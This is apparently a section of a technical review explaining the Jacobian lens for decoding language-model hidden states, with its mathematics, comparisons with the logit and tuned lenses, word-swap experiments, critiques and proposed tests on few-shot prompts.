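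*The Latin Substrate* also looked for the components that choose the script. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the same Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and copied the outputs of five late attention heads from one run to the other.

| Direction of the patch | Patched at the first token only | Patched at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% of outputs switched | 100% |
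| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Zeroing the ten most influential heads turned 20 percent of the Devanagari outputs into Latin letters but never turned Latin outputs into Devanagari. The researchers conclude that the model defaults to Latin letters and that a small group of heads overrides this default. The interventions support this conclusion for ordinary questions in Hindi, but they were not tested on the transliteration prompts. It is therefore unclear whether the model builds the Devanagari word from the romanized pieces or whether the unembedding matrix just returns those pieces until the heads have acted. It would help to remove the romanized component from a middle state during transliteration and check whether the right word still appears.

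## The Jacobian lens

To test whether a model uses a decoded word, an experimenter needs a direction in the hidden state that stands for that word. The experimenter can then remove that direction or exchange it for another. The Jacobian lens gives such a direction for every token at every layer, and it also decodes whole states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find words that a model has computed but may not be about to write.

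### From small changes to a decoder

Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, reaches later positions. At any position t' from t onwards, the final state changes by approximately

(∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) δ

The matrix in front of δ is a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number in the earlier state. It differs between prompts and positions, because the later layers' response depends on the rest of the text. Gurnee and colleagues take the average:

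J_ℓ = E[∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(ℓ,t)], over prompts, positions t, and positions t' ≥ t

They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text similar to a model's pretraining data. The result is one square matrix per layer. They apply it to the whole state, then use the model's usual last steps:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The formula treats the rest of the network as a single linear map. This is an extrapolation, because a Jacobian is accurate only for small changes and the formula applies it to the entire vector h_ℓ.

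If J_ℓ is the identity matrix I, the formula becomes the logit lens. Differentiating the running sum h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + ... + u_L at a single position shows what the logit lens leaves out:

∂h_L / ∂h_ℓ = I + ∂u_(ℓ+1)/∂h_ℓ + ... + ∂u_L/∂h_ℓ

The logit lens keeps only the first term, while the Jacobian lens also includes the average response of the later updates to the state. Any constant that the later layers add has a derivative of zero, so it drops out. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens therefore has no learned constant that could make it return common words by default. At the last layer, J_ℓ is a multiple of the identity. The normalization cancels the multiple, so the lens reproduces the model's output.

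### A disposition, not a prediction

The logit lens treats a state as an unfinished prediction of the next token. The Jacobian lens ranks tokens by how much the state would raise their scores, on average across texts, at the current position or later ones. In a passage of 128 tokens, pairs in which the state and the affected score share a position (t' = t) make up less than 2 percent of the pairs in the average, so effects at later positions can strongly influence the ranking.

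Suppose a state contains two directions in equal amounts. One raises the score of "is" by 1 at the current position only. The other raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 at each of the nine positions after that. Averaged over the ten positions, the effects are 0.1 for "is" and 0.36 for "spider", so the lens ranks "spider" first even though the next token will be "is".

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers decoded to "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

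The Jacobian lens is correspondingly poor at predicting the next token. Through most of the network, it matched the model's final distribution less closely than the logit lens did, and the tuned lens matched that distribution best. A prediction depth from the Jacobian lens would not be comparable with one from the other two lenses. At the answer position of a film-review prompt, the Jacobian lens might also rank a lasting topic such as "film" above both labels.

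### Three lenses on the same states

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate word that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They counted the word as recovered if a lens ranked it among the top k tokens at any layer, and summarized the results over a range of k.

The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step facts and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but large on foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst. The researchers designed the Jacobian lens for these tasks, so the ranking may not hold for finding a label.

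One prompt had the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate "Mars". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments before layer 58 (on a scale from 0 to 100). The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, so someone using it alone would place the answer at far too early a layer. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for translation because of this same tendency to anticipate the output.

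The comparison is also relevant to the claim that early layers guess common words. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing the lens's constant made its output nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions there therefore came from the constant. This supports the suspicion that the decoder supplies words such as "the", although the evidence comes from Claude, not the models Gupta and colleagues studied.

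On two-step facts, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other two lenses. The other lenses' directions also had effects, so Barez and colleagues go too far in describing those lenses as largely lacking any use for interventions. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens very useful in practice and say it captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens.

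### Swapping one word for another

The lens's direction for token a is v_a = J_ℓᵀ w_a, where w_a is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers put the two directions into a matrix V and find the amounts c of each in the state. They swap the two amounts to get c', then compute

h' = h + V(c' − c)

The swap leaves everything orthogonal to the two directions unchanged. Applying it at every token position changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6".

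On 50 two-step questions, with replacement words chosen at random from the same category, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate to compute the answer, rather than the swaps working only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8".

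A harder test used the same direction for several questions. If "China" replaces "France", the model should give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries and none of 48 for number words. Failures were most common where the original word was weakly present in the state.

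The researchers also built concept directions without the lens, by averaging hidden states. They split each direction into a J-space component, which a few lens directions could reproduce, and a remainder. The first results column below gives the share of swaps that put the new item among the top five outputs when the model had to name something it was thinking of. The second gives the share that produced the expected answer to a two-step question.

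| What the swap exchanges | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens components held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only about 6 to 15 percent of the variance of these directions but most of their effect. For these tasks, this result is much better evidence that a model uses the representations identified with a lens than a list of decoded tokens could be.

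A word can appear in the lens without playing a role in the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish text, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language the model named, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its middle layers contained the English word "big", along with the word "Chinese". As further evidence on translation, swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model therefore used a direction close to the English word, although that direction could still represent a concept shared between languages.

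### Where the readings are coherent

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave coherent words from about layer 38 to layer 92 on the 0-to-100 scale. Earlier readings were mostly noise, and later ones shifted to the next token. The early noise could mean that those layers hold no such words or that the lens cannot detect them.

To look for the lower boundary without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the state at that token varied smoothly with the mixture, but from about layer 38 it stayed close to the state for one country or the other.

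Some of the noise in early layers comes from the decoder, since a variant called the R-lens finds meaningful words earlier. It uses the same average but computes the Jacobian differently to keep errors from building up across many layers, for example by treating the scale in each normalization step as a constant. In one two-step question, it found "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the ordinary version needed 14 layers. The R-lens outperformed the ordinary version on all but the smallest models tested, and on most models, erasing its directions lowered accuracy more than erasing those of the ordinary version.

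### What the average keeps

In August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offered a statistical account of the lens. If y = f(h) is the average later state and h has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right side is the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h. If the two sides were exactly equal, the Jacobian lens would be a form of regression, and its contrast with the tuned lens, which Gurnee and colleagues call correlational rather than causal, would largely disappear.

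Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values. The Jacobian and the regression can differ even for Gaussian states, because later states also depend on the hidden states at other token positions, which a Jacobian holds fixed but a regression on h alone does not. Yan and colleagues do allow for errors from non-Gaussian states and from curvature in f, and they found that both errors shrink towards the last layer.

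Their measurements are useful even if the equality fails. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. In many of these pairs, the two positions were the same or close together, so the present token matters much more than expected from its 2 percent share of pairs. Using only the strongest 20 percent of pairs raised an average score for recovering intermediate words from 18.71 to 22.14, but did not help on two-step facts.

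Ostrow and colleagues describe which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, the strength of the lens's response is

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ measures how steady the effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c measures how similar it is across contexts. A direction that strongly affects every text, but in a different way each time, nearly vanishes from the average. Their example of a context that changes such effects is a prompt that announces "today is opposite day". Demonstrations with permuted labels could do the same.

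### Tests on other models

An independent test on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium compared how highly the Jacobian and logit lenses ranked the model's own next token. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, and fitting the Jacobian lens on more text did not help. The Jacobian lens also predicts the next token badly on Claude. More surprisingly, it was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next few tokens on GPT-2. But the test did not include intermediate words or swaps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

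A reviewer invited by Anthropic reproduced several of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 passages. The reviewer finds the evidence from swaps persuasive but considers the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, because nobody has measured its false-positive rate well. The reviewer also warns that English tokens may rank too high if their unembedding rows are longer.

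The review attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens. Yan and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B fit this explanation only for two-step facts. On the other five tasks, a lens built from same-position effects alone recovered more intermediate words than one built from later positions alone.

Two other studies show how much the lens's results depend on the experimenter's choices. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined models that run the same layers repeatedly. Measuring effects on the last state gave unusable readings, but a different target state gave directions that changed the models' answers as expected. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens scores to predict whether a model would output a particular marker. With Anthropic's scoring method, the median AUROC over four benchmarks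 was 0.531, close to chance. A longer word list raised it to 0.717.

### Single tokens and other limits

Each direction stands for one token, so a concept can appear in the lens's output only if the vocabulary has a token for it. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Few-shot labels such as "very positive" and "very negative" would have the same problem.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a remedy called the template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words, and derived each word's direction from the average hidden state at the end of its passages. The method works about equally well for words of any length, but like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer, and someone has to choose the vocabulary beforehand. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the lens directions of several single-token words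 to get one direction each for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

The lens also returns a list of words without the relations between them. For example, it may return "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which depends on which. Gurnee and colleagues add that they cannot make sense of some readings, have no firm criterion for where intermediate content ends and output begins, and do not know how their findings vary with model size.

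### Prompts with demonstrations

Nobody appears to have tried the Jacobian lens on prompts with labelled demonstrations, so its value for few-shot experiments is untested. The nearest case in Gurnee and colleagues' paper is a prompt with a list of past choices between A and B, the last of which is A. The prompt also includes a statement that the latest outcome made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and to answer with one letter.

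At the end of the happy version, the middle layers decoded to "repeat" and "continuation", and the model answered "A". In the sad version they decoded to "switch" and "change", and it answered "B". Swapping these directions between the versions reversed both answers. This suggests the lens can detect a rule for choosing a letter before it detects the letter. However, this prompt names both strategies, whereas in a few-shot experiment the model has to infer the rule from demonstrations.

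Word lists are another partial parallel. After Sonnet 4.5 had read a few animals from a long list, the lens ranked nearly all the animals on the list highly, including those the model had not yet read. Demonstrations pairing countries with their capitals would probably make many capitals rank highly too, as they do when a function vector is decoded.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) studied a setting closer to misleading demonstrations, in which models gave up their own answer to agree with a majority. The pressure came from other agents' opinions rather than from solved examples. The paper applied the logit lens and the Jacobian lens at the last prompt token and found that the models still represented their original premise.

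A simple case illustrates what the lens would show after wrong demonstrations. Let x be the strength with which a middle layer marks a review as favourable, and let the model's final preference for "positive" over "negative" be s × x, where s is 1 in ordinary text and −1 in a prompt with permuted labels. If 1 percent of the lens's corpus reverses the labels, the average Jacobian is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. On the permuted prompt, the lens would show a preference of 0.98x for "positive", while the model's actual preference is −x.

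The lens should therefore favour the true class in the middle layers and switch to the wrong label near the end. It might also show "opposite" or "switch" if the model represents the reversal as a rule. With "A" and "B" as labels, the effects of x on the letters would differ between contexts and nearly cancel when averaged, so neither letter should rank clearly above the other until the late layers. Halawi and colleagues found these patterns with the logit lens, but here the averaging alone could produce them.

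One check would be to fit a second lens on prompts with permuted labels. In the simple case, its average Jacobian is −1, so it would decode the same state as "negative". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses a related method, which groups hidden states into eight clusters per layer and averages the Jacobians within each cluster.

Classification also may not depend on these directions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at each position, Sonnet 4.5's scores on sentiment classification and MMLU hardly changed, while its performance on two-step reasoning collapsed. However, they kept the directions for tokens among the model's ten most probable outputs, which would often include the label words.

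Swapping label directions at the answer position could directly test how the decoded labels affect the answer. The test applies when, after permuted demonstrations, the model answers "negative" to a favourable review but its middle layers decode to "positive". The swap would exchange the two words' directions in those layers. If later layers apply the reversed rule to the decoded label, the answer should change to "positive". If the label merely adds to the output, "negative" should become more probable. No change would suggest that the model gets its answer from something else, such as late attention to the demonstrations.
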